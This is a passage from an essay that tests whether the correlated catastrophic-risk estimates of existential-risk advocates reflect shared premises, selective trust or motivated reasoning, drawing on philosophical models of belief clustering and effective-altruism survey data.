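A shared premise can produce this correlation without any bias. If the premise explains the correlation, the correlation should vanish both among forecasters who all hold the premise and among those who all reject it, because within each group the premise affects everyone's answers equally. Surveys should therefore ask about the likely premises as well as the risks.

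A correlation can survive this check without bias if a second premise also affects the forecasts. If half the forecasters hold each of two unrelated premises, and each premise has a tenfold effect, the overall correlation is about 0.51. Among people who agree about the first premise, it is still 0.34. People may also describe their own beliefs inaccurately. If a fifth of the forecasters in the original example gave the wrong answer about whether they held the premise, the correlation among those who claimed to hold it would be 0.25.

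The check can also make a group look better than it should. If the survey asked whether the world is heading for disaster, the answers would largely repeat the risk estimates, and comparing only people who gave the same answer would remove most of the correlation whatever its cause. A narrower question would be better, such as how many arms-control treaties the great powers will sign in the next ten years.

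The size of the premise's effect matters a great deal. With everything else as in the example, the results are:

| Effect of the premise on both estimates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | less than 0.001 |
| 3 times higher | 0.10 |
| 10 times higher | 0.34 |
| 100 times higher | 0.67 |

This is awkward for defenders, because some of the best-known links are small. Ord guessed that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. His figure for great-power war doesn't help much either. Suppose the chance of such a war is one in three. If ruling it out would cut the total risk by a tenth, then the risk in a world that has the war is only about a third higher than in a world that doesn't. If that applied equally to AI and pandemics, even a group split between people certain of war and people certain of peace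 would show a correlation of only about 0.01. (Estimates for nuclear war would of course depend on it much more.)

Combinations of disasters also tend to add less risk than people expect. Two unrelated events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If extreme warming had a 1 in 20 chance and made that risk ten times higher, the overall risk would rise only to about 1.45 in 10,000. Wiblin suspected that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong because the detail makes them vivid. Ord replied that this could well be right, but that it is dangerously easy to come up with a bias that would explain whatever an opponent believes.

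All of these figures are rough guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the risk of existential catastrophe directly from war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%, a fortyfold range. Ord also said that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

A general belief about how resilient societies are seems the premise most likely to have a large effect. Someone who thinks that societies nearly always contain disasters and recover from them could reasonably give estimates for every danger that are a tenth as high as those of someone who doubts this. One could measure this effect by asking forecasters for two sets of estimates, one assuming that societies are resilient and one assuming that they are fragile. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's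 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, who disagreed about the danger from AI, would be a suitable kind of group to ask.

### When people hold the premise for bad reasons

The correlation in the example is 0.34 whether the forecasters adopted their premise after studying the evidence or because they liked it. If that correlation disappears among people who agree on the premise, they probably had no other shared bias when they derived their estimates from it. But the premise itself may still be the product of motivated reasoning, and then every estimate that depends on it will be wrong in the same direction.

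A listener can correct for this without ignoring the forecasters. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% but would have said 0.1% without the premise. A listener who distrusts the forecaster's reasons for holding the premise, and gives it a 20% chance of being true after looking at the evidence, would estimate the risk at 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%. The listener should correct the nuclear estimate in the same way. Discounting both estimates again because they agree would correct for the same premise twice.

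People who hold a premise because it suits them may apply it only where it suits them. Someone who expects governments to fail to cooperate on AI should have less confidence in the treaty they propose as a solution. Someone who expects biotechnology to become cheap enough for terrorists should expect vaccines and tests to become cheaper too. Attackers may gain more than defenders, but that needs a separate argument.

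### Separating values from probabilities

Advocates often share a concern for future generations, which can explain why they prioritize several risks. Suppose Clara and David both put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and from pandemics at 0.1%. David counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Clara also counts 800 billion who might live later, so she considers extinction about a hundred times as bad as he does. She may want governments to spend far more on reducing both risks, while he prefers to spend the money on malaria. But her concern for future people gives her no reason to raise her estimate of the AI risk to 10%.

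*Existential risk as common cause* argues that people with very different values should all prioritise preventing extinction. Someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living should want to prevent extinction because it would end all art, and roughly the same applies to friendship or knowledge. The essay exempts egoists, people who put duties to those close to them first, people who think life is bad on balance, and people who think morality requires them to honour a value in their own conduct rather than produce more of it. For everyone else, the argument still requires extinction to be fairly likely, fairly soon, and preventable, none of which can be established by loving art. The essay admits that such convergence is often suspicious when people are persuading themselves or others.

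A survey could test this by asking people how likely each catastrophe is and, separately, how much they care about future generations and how they would spend a budget. If people who care more about the future want to spend more on prevention but give the same probabilities as everyone else, their values are enough to explain the difference in spending. If they also give higher probabilities, their values can't justify those. Motivated reasoning still might not be the cause, since people who care about the future may have read more about the risks, and people who think extinction is likely may have started to care about the future as a result.

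The question about probability has to be about extinction or numbers of deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people remain alive and prosperous. People with different values may disagree about whether a comfortable world run by machines has lost anything important, so two people could expect the same future and give different probabilities of "existential catastrophe".

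Some people give these risks priority without holding the usual values. In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, a full-time AI safety researcher says they are highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing) and don't really identify as a longtermist. The researcher thinks these disagreements make almost no difference to what they should do. That conclusion depends on a fairly high estimate of the risk, which longtermist values can't have produced. A critic could suggest other motives, since the researcher had recently joined Anthropic, an AI company.

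How much values matter also depends on how much people have already spent on reducing existential risk. A contributor to the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would pass a government cost-benefit analysis at any price below $16.5 trillion. The contributor also guesses that, after the first billion dollars, further donations might achieve 10 to 100 times less, so someone who cares only about the near term could easily prefer to fund malaria nets. People can therefore support the first programmes without caring about distant generations, but may need to care about them to support much larger budgets.

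### Policies that are best for everything

It is much odder to believe that the same policy is the best response to both AI and pandemics than to believe that both are dangerous, which is not odd at all. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), using an imagined character, Oliver, who says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver answers that donating to the opera is also the best way to improve human welfare.

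Lewis suggests plotting every option on a graph, with its value for the arts on one axis and its value for welfare on the other. If the two values are unrelated, the best option for the arts is no more likely than any other to be the best for welfare. If they are perfectly correlated, the same option is best for both. Usually they are weakly correlated, and the points form an ellipse. The best option for the arts is then more likely than the others to be best for welfare, but it still probably isn't.

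One reason is trade-offs at the extremes. In the general population, good runners tend to be good throwers, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. The other reason is chance. Only one option is the best for the arts, but many others are nearly as good, and one of those will probably have some advantage that makes it better for welfare.

For example, suppose there are 100 policies, and the best one against pandemics is certain to be among the ten best against AI. Suppose the best policy against AI is three times as likely to be the best against pandemics as each of the other nine. Its chance of being best against pandemics is then 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%. That is far higher than the 1% it would have if the two aims were unrelated, but some other policy is still probably better against pandemics. If nuclear war had the same relationship to AI, independently of pandemics, the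 chance that one policy was best against all three would be about 6%.

Lewis says convergence is less surprising when there are few options, the aims are closely correlated, or the best options are far ahead of the rest. He also allows for innocent explanations, such as Oliver knowing things about the opera that outsiders don't. Eleanor could check this by seeing whether opera insiders also do better on related questions. Oliver may also have a reason she hasn't considered. In a comment on Lewis's essay, the head of Giving What We Can, which at the time focused on global poverty, said that people often ask her to argue that fighting poverty is the best cause, although she is deeply uncertain about it. Someone in her position can look biased when she is only arguing the side that debate organisers asked her to take.

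The Dossier accuses advocates of suspicious convergence when it complains that they propose central control whatever the danger. Suppose an advocate says that a powerful international regulator would be the best policy against AI, pandemics and nuclear war. This is surprising, because the dangers seem to call for different policies, such as limits on AI training, faster vaccines and hotlines between governments. Another commenter cites the Tinbergen rule in economics, which holds that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. Lewis would be more suspicious still if the advocate had wanted the regulator before hearing about AI, or if they mentioned some benefit for pandemics, dismissed the alternatives as speculative and never compared them.

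The advocate could reply that the benefits all follow from one fact. A commenter defends veganism this way, arguing that plant foods both need less land and cause lower emissions because animals use much of their food for moving and thinking instead of growing meat. Similarly, reducing hostility between great powers would help with every danger that such hostility makes worse. But it might not be the best policy against any of them, and it would do nothing about asteroids.

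Another reply is that "international regulation" is a class of policies, which could include the best one for each danger. Lewis accepts that convergence is less surprising for a large class than for a single option. He still finds it surprising if a small part of the available options keeps containing the best one as the number of aims grows. An advocate who makes this reply is no longer claiming that one policy is best for everything, and has to say which regulation suits which danger.

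The most convincing reply is the weaker claim that a general policy can be the best single choice without being the best against any one danger. Suppose each of three specialised policies scores 10 against its own danger and 2 against each of the other two, for a total of 14. A general policy that scores 7 against each danger totals 21, so it is the best choice for someone who can adopt only one policy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly argues that, because risks are connected, people shouldn't only work directly on existential risks.

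Ord warned that this way of thinking can encourage motivated reasoning too. Once indirect work counts as reducing existential risk, people can easily decide that whatever they already wanted to do qualifies. Education, for instance, might make every catastrophe a little less likely, but many people already work on it and one more person would add little. An advocate of a general policy should be able to name the danger it handles worst and to name a specialised policy that would handle that danger better.

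## Deciding what agreement on unrelated questions shows

A shared premise could explain why people who fear AI also fear engineered viruses, but not why they would be unusually likely to believe, say, that fish feel pain or to prefer one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Those questions are unrelated to the danger from AI, so agreement on them would suggest that people weren't working out each answer from the evidence.

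Philosophers have mostly used examples from American politics to argue about what agreement on unrelated questions shows. Their arguments depend on conditions that may not hold for catastrophic risk, so it helps to see first how the arguments work in politics.

### Why opposite clusters look suspicious

Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, notes that Americans who support affirmative action also tend to support abortion, although neither position is evidence for the other. According to *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008), an online extract from the same essay, one would at first expect no correlation if people formed political beliefs purely by reasoning. But Huemer allows for the innocent explanation that some people may be better than others at finding the truth. If affirmative action is just and abortion is permissible, these people will tend to believe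 both, and the two beliefs will correlate.

Good judgement can explain only one cluster of views, though. People with poor judgement should make scattered mistakes, but American politics has two large groups that give opposite answers. If either liberals or conservatives are right about every disputed issue, the other group is wrong about all of them. Huemer thinks it implausible that large numbers of people have a general tendency to believe falsehoods, so he concludes that probably neither cluster is the true one.

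Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, makes the same argument with a physics quiz. Physicists would mostly answer correctly, so their answers would cluster. Everyone else would guess, and on questions with two options they would get about half right. Nobody would expect a second cluster of people who got nearly everything wrong, because guessing is as unlikely to get everything wrong as to get everything right. Someone guessing on nine such questions has a 1 in 512 chance of missing them all.

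Suppose 10,000 people answer five unrelated yes-or-no questions, and half of them have a 90% chance of saying yes to each. The other half either guess or have a 90% chance of saying no.

| | Other half guess | Other half lean towards no |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes to all five | about 3,110 | about 2,950 |
| People who say no to all five | about 160 | about 2,950 |
| Correlation between any two answers | 0.19 | 0.64 |

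The answers correlate in both cases, so a correlation on unrelated questions isn't enough to support Huemer's argument. The size of the correlation isn't enough either, because two opposed camps whose members gave their camp's typical answer only 72% of the time would also produce a correlation of 0.19. To tell the two cases apart, one has to count the people who answer no to every question.

Joshi relies on a survey by Simon Cullen for evidence that political opinions cluster. Cullen asked 406 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk how far they agreed with statements on nine issues. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans, and support for a carbon tax correlated at 0.38 with support for same-sex marriage. For comparison, Joshi notes that height and weight correlate at about 0.4 among male college students.

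The survey's data also went through principal component analysis, a method that looks for the single scale along which people's answers differ most. It found one such scale, which explained 44.2% of the variation. If the nine answers had been unrelated, the best scale would have explained little more than a ninth of it, or 11%. One can translate the 44.2% into a typical correlation, r, by supposing that every pair of answers correlates equally (ignoring whether the sign is plus or minus):

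share explained = (1 + 8r) / 9, so r = (9 × 0.442 − 1) / 8 ≈ 0.37.

On yes-or-no questions that split the population evenly, a correlation of 0.37 would let someone correctly guess a stranger's answer to one question from their answer to another about 69% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but many people could still have mixed views. The analysis also can't show whether the respondents form two camps, because a population with most people near the middle of the scale and a few at each end could give the same 44.2%.

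Joshi acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether one scale is enough. He describes work by Weeden and Kurzban, who found that Americans' opinions on race and economics were linked, but were less closely tied to their opinions on religious issues such as abortion. Among white Americans with the most education and skills, however, opinions on all of these issues were linked. Many catastrophic-risk advocates work at universities and research institutes. If educated people generally have more tightly linked opinions, a critic should compare these advocates with other educated people, not with the general public.

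### Explaining repeated error

One mistake can make a person wrong about many things. Joshi's example is an engineer who plans a moon landing using 2.62 metres per second squared for the moon's gravity, when the true figure is 1.62. Her calculations will be wrong throughout. Similarly, if libertarianism is false, a libertarian will be consistently wrong about state spending on health care, housing and unemployment insurance. Joshi accepts both cases because the errors in each follow from one core mistake, which makes the questions related. He thinks the two parties' clusters of views would raise no special problem if a single principle lay behind everything they disagreed about.

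He is strict about what counts as such a principle. One candidate, that helping people matters more the worse off they are, doesn't connect liberal positions on the minimum wage, affirmative action and immigration, though it may seem to. Each position also depends on separate facts. Someone who accepts the principle could reach conservative positions by believing that minimum wages destroy jobs, that affirmative action harms the students it is meant to help, and that America should give places to Ethiopians before Mexicans because Ethiopia is poorer. And if it takes five principles to connect nine issues, one still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

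Bad information can also cause repeated error. Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, replies to Joshi that people who reason well from misleading evidence will reach false conclusions without any strange psychology. Someone who relies on one bad news source may be wrong about both climate change and vaccines. Joshi could accept much of this, since he says the two parties may be responding rationally to different evidence, and he advises partisans to look for the evidence that the other side usually sees. Either side can accuse the other of having bad sources, so a partisan can't use this explanation to determine which side is right.

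Dellsén also points out that partisans don't have to think their own side is always right. Suppose a partisan expects her side to be right on 60% of the disputed questions. The other side gives the opposite answers, so she must expect it to be right on 40%, which is only slightly worse than guessing. If she expects her side to be right on 95%, the other side is right on only 5%, and she has much more error to explain. Joshi agrees that the pressure to moderate depends on how much error a partisan has to attribute to her opponents.

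### Hedden's case for trusting a cluster

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that people who find themselves in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything, even when there are several clusters. He first tightens Joshi's definition, which counts questions as unrelated if an answer to one doesn't commit a person to any answer to the other. Hedden objects that supporting public health care doesn't commit anyone to supporting public education, yet the two are obviously connected.

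Huemer's definition, which calls two beliefs unrelated if neither would be evidence for or against the other, has a subtler problem. Once we know that opinions on guns and abortion form two clusters, learning that one cluster is right about guns gives us some reason to think it is right about abortion too, so the definition no longer counts these beliefs as unrelated. Hedden therefore suggests calling two beliefs unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given only the first-order evidence, which here means evidence about guns and abortion themselves, not about who believes what.

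In his model, a large population answers several unrelated questions, each with two possible answers. Some people think independently, and they all have the same chance, above 0.5, of getting each question right. He calls this chance their competence. An independent thinker's success on a question doesn't depend on anyone else's success or on their own success with other questions. The rest are followers, who each pick an opinion leader at random from a preselected group of independent thinkers and copy all of that leader's answers.

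Take five questions and 10,000 independent thinkers with a competence of 0.6. The chance of getting everything right is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, so about 778 people do. The table gives the number of people for each particular pattern of answers, such as being wrong only about the second question:

| Errors | Number of such patterns | People per pattern, competence 0.6 | People per pattern, competence 0.4 |
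|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 778 | 102 |
| 1 | 5 | 518 | 154 |
| 2 | 10 | 346 | 230 |
| 3 | 10 | 230 | 346 |
| 4 | 5 | 154 | 518 |
| 5 | 1 | 102 | 778 |

If people have a competence of 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of being right on each question, most of them make some mistake, but they make different ones. The completely correct set of answers is therefore more common than any other single set, and Hedden calls the people around it the truth cluster. Any other cluster must consist of followers. If there are two clusters and a person at the centre of one has no idea which is the truth cluster, that person has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, up from 7.8% before learning of the clusters.

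This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people in politics argue about the questions that divide the two clusters. The person can be almost certain of the answers on which both clusters agree, but confidence in each disputed answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. The disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong together, so the chance that all of them are right can be as high as the chance that any particular one is. On these questions, Hedden and Joshi both recommend less confidence to someone who knows only that the clusters exist.

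Hedden adds that people usually know more than that. For example, they have evidence about the minimum wage itself, and they may know whether they copied their opinions from a leader. But I would be wary of relying on people's memory of having thought for themselves, and so would Joshi. He cites an experiment in which people's attitudes to a policy depended almost entirely on their party's stated position, although they denied that their party had influenced them.

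The shape of a cluster might also help show whether people agree because they are right or because they follow a leader. In Hedden's model, many people come close to the correct pattern of answers by chance, so the numbers fall gradually around it. Followers copy every answer, so the numbers fall sharply around their leader's pattern. Suppose 1,000 people follow a leader who has made two mistakes. The leader's pattern now has 1,346 people, more than the 778 who are right about everything, but the patterns that differ from the leader's by one answer have only 230 or 518 each. The largest cluster is wrong, and the sharp drop around it is a sign that people copied. Hedden warns that this depends on followers copying every answer. If they copied only most of them, the numbers would fall gradually around their leader's pattern too.

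The more serious problem is the assumption that competence is above 0.5. If it is 0.4, as in the last column of the table, 778 people get everything wrong and only 102 get everything right. The most common pattern is then completely false, and the counts fall just as gradually as answers differ from it. If competence is 0.6 on three questions and 0.4 on the other two, the most common pattern has two errors. The cluster forms around whichever answers independent people tend to favour.

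A weather forecaster whose competence was 0.4 would soon find out, but someone estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100, or offering reassurance about it, would not. Critics who say that science fiction or a shared habit of reasoning misleads advocates are claiming that the advocates' competence on these questions is below 0.5, so an argument that assumes it is above 0.5 can't answer them.

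Hedden's truth cluster also differs from clustering as critics measure it. Among his independent thinkers, 60% get the second question right whether or not they got the first right, so the correlation between answers is zero. One combination of answers is still the most common, but correlations like those in Cullen's survey would have to come from the followers, or from some people being more competent than others, as in the physics quiz. Hedden suspects that his model is unrealistic in many ways, but says it shows at least that clustering need not be suspicious.

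### How trust can link unrelated beliefs

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulate a population in which unrelated beliefs become linked even though nobody wants any particular conclusion. One can think of the agents as doctors. For each of two unrelated conditions, every doctor chooses between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is better in both cases. Doctors start with random degrees of belief that each new treatment is better. Those who favour a new treatment try it on several patients and tell everyone the results, while those who favour the old one generate no new evidence.

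If the doctors trust each other completely, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor instead make them trust each other less the more their beliefs differ. When a doctor hears a result from a colleague, her confidence that it really happened is

1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

Here p is how likely she thought the result was beforehand, and m is the general level of mistrust. The distance d covers both conditions, so a disagreement about one reduces trust on the other.

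Suppose Maya and Tom differ by 0.8 in their degree of belief about the first treatment and by only 0.1 about the second. Tom reports a result on the second treatment that Maya thought 75% likely, and m is 1.2. If she considered only their views on that treatment, she would be 97% confident in his report. But when she considers both treatments, the distance d is √(0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.81. Her confidence is then about 76%, barely higher than before, because they disagree about the first treatment. Once d × m reaches 1, a report has no effect. Above 1, in one version of the model, it moves the listener's belief in the opposite direction.

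Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. With little mistrust, the doctors mostly agreed on the truth. With more mistrust, they split into groups on both conditions, and the two beliefs correlated more strongly than in comparison runs where the doctors judged trust separately for each condition. At very high mistrust, the correlation weakened because the doctors split into four groups, one for each combination of beliefs.

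They also tried starting with a population already divided about one subject. When a new subject came up, people tended to divide along the same line, but chance determined which side got the new question right. Mistrust also made the population less accurate overall, because doctors who wrongly preferred the old treatment ignored the colleagues who were testing the new one.

The blog post *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* repeats the exercise with 200 agents, three questions and a simpler rule for trust. Some agents found the truth on all three questions, and the others formed factions that were each wrong about at least one. The post attributes the factions to undeserved mistrust, since every agent in the model reports honestly. One reader replied that if people sometimes slant their evidence, distrusting those who disagree might work better than believing everyone. Another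 noted that if trust never fell to zero, enough evidence would eventually bring everyone to the truth.

Dellsén argues that this kind of mistrust is often rational. If I think you are wrong about climate change, I should suspect that your reasoning or your sources are poor, and they may have misled you about vaccines as well. The inference is weaker when the subjects have little in common. If I think you are wrong about the climate, that gives me little reason to doubt that you know the state of your own finances. When each person reasons this way, everyone can still end up worse off, because people stop learning from those who could correct them.

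Weatherall and O'Connor present their model as an account of how factions could form, without claiming that real ones formed this way. Even that possibility considerably weakens the charge of motivated reasoning. Ordinary caution about whom to trust can produce agreement on unrelated questions, so a critic can't conclude from that agreement alone that people believe what they want to believe.

### Whether advocates have an opposite cluster

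Huemer's and Joshi's argument requires two opposed clusters of views. Estimates of risk roughly fit this pattern, since XPT participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high ones for others. Either the people with low estimates or the people with high ones are wrong about several dangers at once, depending on whether the dangers are grave or slight.

But a single mistake about how resilient societies are, like the engineer's wrong figure for gravity, could cause either kind of repeated error. Risk estimates are too closely connected to count as unrelated, so Joshi's argument gives neither side much reason to moderate its views. The argument would be stronger if the two sides also disagreed about several questions that had no such connection.

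Negativity bias is the tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some researchers think conservatives have more of it than liberals. Joshi argues that this wouldn't show which side is mistaken, because the right amount of attention to danger depends on how dangerous the world is. Likewise, people who warn of catastrophe may well be more alert to threats than others are, but a critic can't call that an error without first showing that the threats are small.

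Outside the subject of risk, advocates probably don't face a group that consistently holds the opposite views. Their critics disagree even with each other. The Dossier rejects warnings about both climate change and AI, while Pinker regards climate change as a serious problem and doubts that AI will cause extinction. A few examples can't settle this, but these critics look more like the people with scattered answers in the physics quiz than like a group with shared opposing views. If so, advocates may agree with one another because they are good judges, which is Huemer's innocent explanation.

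Advocates could also cluster because they copied a leader. In Hedden's model, a leader with a 60% chance of being right on each of five questions has only a 7.8% chance of being right on all five, and so does each follower. The absence of an opposite cluster removes one reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the advocates are right. Hedden's model gives them little further support, because it assumes that people are competent on questions with no feedback and that they reach their answers independently. People who read the same few books and work at the same few institutes don't reach their answers independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

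### Choosing questions that really are unrelated

Hedden's definition gives a practical way to decide which of the advocates' shared views to examine. Two views are related if learning for certain that one is true, without learning who believes it, would make the other more likely. Learning that the great powers will cooperate for a century would lower a sensible estimate of the danger from both AI and nuclear weapons, so those estimates are related. Learning that fish feel pain would not change a sensible estimate of either danger.

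Sometimes it is harder to tell whether two questions are unrelated. Field found that opinions about the welfare of AI systems had little to do with respondents' other beliefs about AI, which counts slightly against the critics. But the questions are partly related, because a person might think that an AI with goals of its own is both more dangerous and more likely to have welfare. Concern for future generations seems to lead to support for slowing AI down, but someone just as concerned might want AI sooner, to cure diseases or prevent other disasters. As with the minimum wage, the conclusion depends on further facts, and the shared value can't explain why so many people agree about those facts.

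Opinions can also go together because some people have a general taste for unpopular ideas. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of taking AI risk seriously, suggested that people who state one contrarian view are more likely than average to hold others. For example, he thought someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center may also be more likely to believe in homeopathy. He knew of no experiment that confirmed this, but it is plausible. Worrying about AI was itself an unusual view when he wrote in 2009.

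A good survey would therefore include some unpopular ideas that the advocates' community accepts and some that it rejects. It would ask both advocates and people with similar education who work on something else. If advocates were more likely than the others to accept both kinds of idea, that would suggest a taste for contrarian ideas. If they were more likely to accept the ideas their community favours but not the ones it rejects, that would suggest selection or the influence of other members. The researchers should choose the questions before seeing any answers, because anyone who searches through enough opinions will find a few that happen to correlate.

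Comparing separate communities would also help. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, chance determines which beliefs go together, so two communities with no contact should often end up with different combinations. A shared premise should produce the same combination everywhere. If people who worry about AI in Beijing, Cambridge and San Francisco held the same view about fish despite having little contact, that would be a reason to look for an overlooked link between the two questions. If only the San Francisco group held it, local trust or conformity would be a better explanation.

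Suppose such a survey did find that advocates share views on unrelated questions. Take an observer who starts out giving a 40% chance to shared evidence and premises as the explanation for the advocates' agreement, 30% to selective trust and 30% to motivated reasoning. For illustration, say that the survey's result had a probability of 0.1 under shared evidence and premises and 0.8 under each of the other two. The observer's probabilities become:

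- shared evidence and premises: 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.52 ≈ 8%
- selective trust: 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.52 ≈ 46%
- motivated reasoning: 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

Agreement on unrelated questions is strong evidence against the defence that advocates simply looked at the same evidence, but it is no evidence against the possibility that they trusted each other too much. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), published in *Social Epistemology*, describes the same difficulty in research on political parties. A Republican who adopts other Republicans' views on the climate may want to belong, or may think that people who share her values are more likely to be right and less likely to deceive her. Her survey answers would be the same either way. They might differ if she learned that her party had a poor record on the subject, since that would be a reason to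 stop trusting it but not to stop wanting to belong.

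## Tracing how people came to hold the views

Advocates may agree with one another because they want to belong, because they trust each other, or because they were alike from the start. A survey taken on one day can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of when each person came to hold each view can help. If people developed their fears only after joining the group, that would suggest the group influenced them, but not necessarily that they are biased, since a newcomer may have heard a good argument for the first time.

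### Joining, staying and leaving

Suppose 100 people join a group in the same year, and half of them worry about AI. Over the next five years, nobody changes their mind. But the group talks about AI constantly, which bores the people who don't worry about it, and 30 of them leave, along with 10 who do worry. Of the 60 who remain, 40 (67%) worry about AI. A researcher who compares them with new members, half of whom worry, will conclude that membership persuades people, even though nobody changed their mind. Tracking down the 40 who left would correct the mistake.

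Veterans can also differ from newcomers because the group used to recruit different kinds of people. Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying the same people before they join and again later, including those who leave. News during that time can also change people's views, so researchers also need to survey similar people who didn't join. If the share who are worried rises by 20 percentage points among those who joined and by 15 among those who didn't, membership accounts for only about 5 points of the rise.

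No published study of an existential-risk community appears to meet all these conditions. The closest substitute is a regular survey of effective altruists. It covers a wider group than people who warn of catastrophe, and its questions are about which causes deserve resources, not how likely each catastrophe is.

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched the answers of 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 demoted it. If people had been equally likely to raise or demote AI, a split this uneven would occur far less often than once in a thousand tries. Other work on the far future gained a net 14 supporters, while global poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13.

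So some members did change their minds after joining, mostly towards a cause the community was promoting. But they may have been responding to news such as an AI system beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the survey had no comparison group of outsiders who saw the same news. People who left the community between the two rounds of the survey are also unlikely to have answered both.

The same survey shows that differences between veterans and newcomers may reflect changes in who joined, rather than gradual persuasion. In 2017, people who had discovered the movement by 2013 favoured the cause of AI more, and poverty less, than later arrivals did. Two years earlier, however, newcomers were less keen on poverty than veterans were, so the kind of people joining had probably changed. Hurford and Barnett accept that the veterans may have had different dispositions all along.

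Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* instead asked people to recall whether they had changed their main cause since joining. Of 1,944 respondents, 42% said they had, most of them from global poverty. Among those who chose the long-term future when limited to one broad cause, 55% had changed cause and the other 45% had presumably arrived with that priority. This suggests that selection and later changes of mind both contributed a good deal, although memory is unreliable and the sample again leaves out people who quit.

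People's priorities also varied with how they found the movement. Those who came through 80,000 Hours, which promotes work on AI, had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher priority. Those who came through The Life You Can Save, a charity concerned with global poverty, had 2.3 times the odds of rating poverty higher. But the statistical models explained at most about 15% of the variation in priorities.

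### Whether membership makes people fear everything

If the community taught its members a general fear of catastrophe, the most involved members should give every catastrophe higher priority than less involved members do. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged respondents rated AI, animal welfare and building the movement higher than less engaged respondents did, but the two groups rated biosecurity and nuclear security similarly. In 2022, highly engaged respondents also favoured biosecurity more strongly, according to a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

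People's priorities may also affect how much they engage with a community. Someone who cares about AI will find more jobs and conversations in a community that talks about it than someone who cares about climate change will.

Shared values don't explain the combination of concerns very well either. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss examined agreement with four ideas in the 2022 data: that the very long-term future matters most, that improbable but large benefits are worth pursuing, that people should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most future value will come from digital minds. People who agreed with one idea tended to agree with the others, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.47. Those who accepted the four ideas gave AI a higher priority, but the ideas were much more weakly associated with support for biosecurity and nuclear security. Yet in earlier years the survey's analysts had found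 that people's ratings of AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk tended to go together, so enthusiasm for digital minds isn't the main link between the three.

The survey also included a question about whether ants have more than a 10% chance of being able to feel something such as pain, which has no obvious connection to catastrophe. In 2022, 56% of respondents agreed that they do. If people gradually learned this view as members, those who joined long ago should hold it most often, but recent arrivals were more likely to agree. That suggests selection, or that educated people outside the movement had changed their views about insects. A matched sample of outsiders would help to distinguish between these explanations.

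The causes the movement takes up affect who joins it. In a supplementary survey, Elsey and Moss asked members whether they would still have joined if the movement had largely ignored the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% said this was at least probable, while 32% thought they would more likely have stayed away.

### People who leave and people who never get in

Studies of people who leave the community mostly cover how many leave or why, not what they believe about extinction. *More empirical data on value drift* counts someone as having dropped out if they stop both engaging with the community and working in careers it considers high-impact. It focuses on roughly 2,000 highly engaged members and deliberately leaves aside whether people had good reasons for leaving.

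*Retention in EA* draws on conversations with about 20 people, mostly local organisers, who blamed departures on burnout, major life events, a poor cultural fit and a lack of ways to contribute. They didn't list disagreement about AI, though an organiser might well describe a sceptic as a poor cultural fit. In *Updates on community health survey results*, 16% of people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied said that an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or the long term was a very important reason. Some sceptics may therefore be leaving, as in the invented group above, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

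Training courses offer a better opportunity, because their organisers know who applied. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of 342 participants (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (37%) were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. But everyone had chosen to apply for a course on AI safety, so many were probably already worried and might have found such work without the course.

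Studying selective fellowships could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could ask all applicants to estimate several risks, ask again two years later, and compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar initially, so any later gap would be mostly due to the programme. Such surveys are fairly easy to run. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked people the same questions before and after a talk at Harvard and matched the answers of 89 of them.

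### How small the community is

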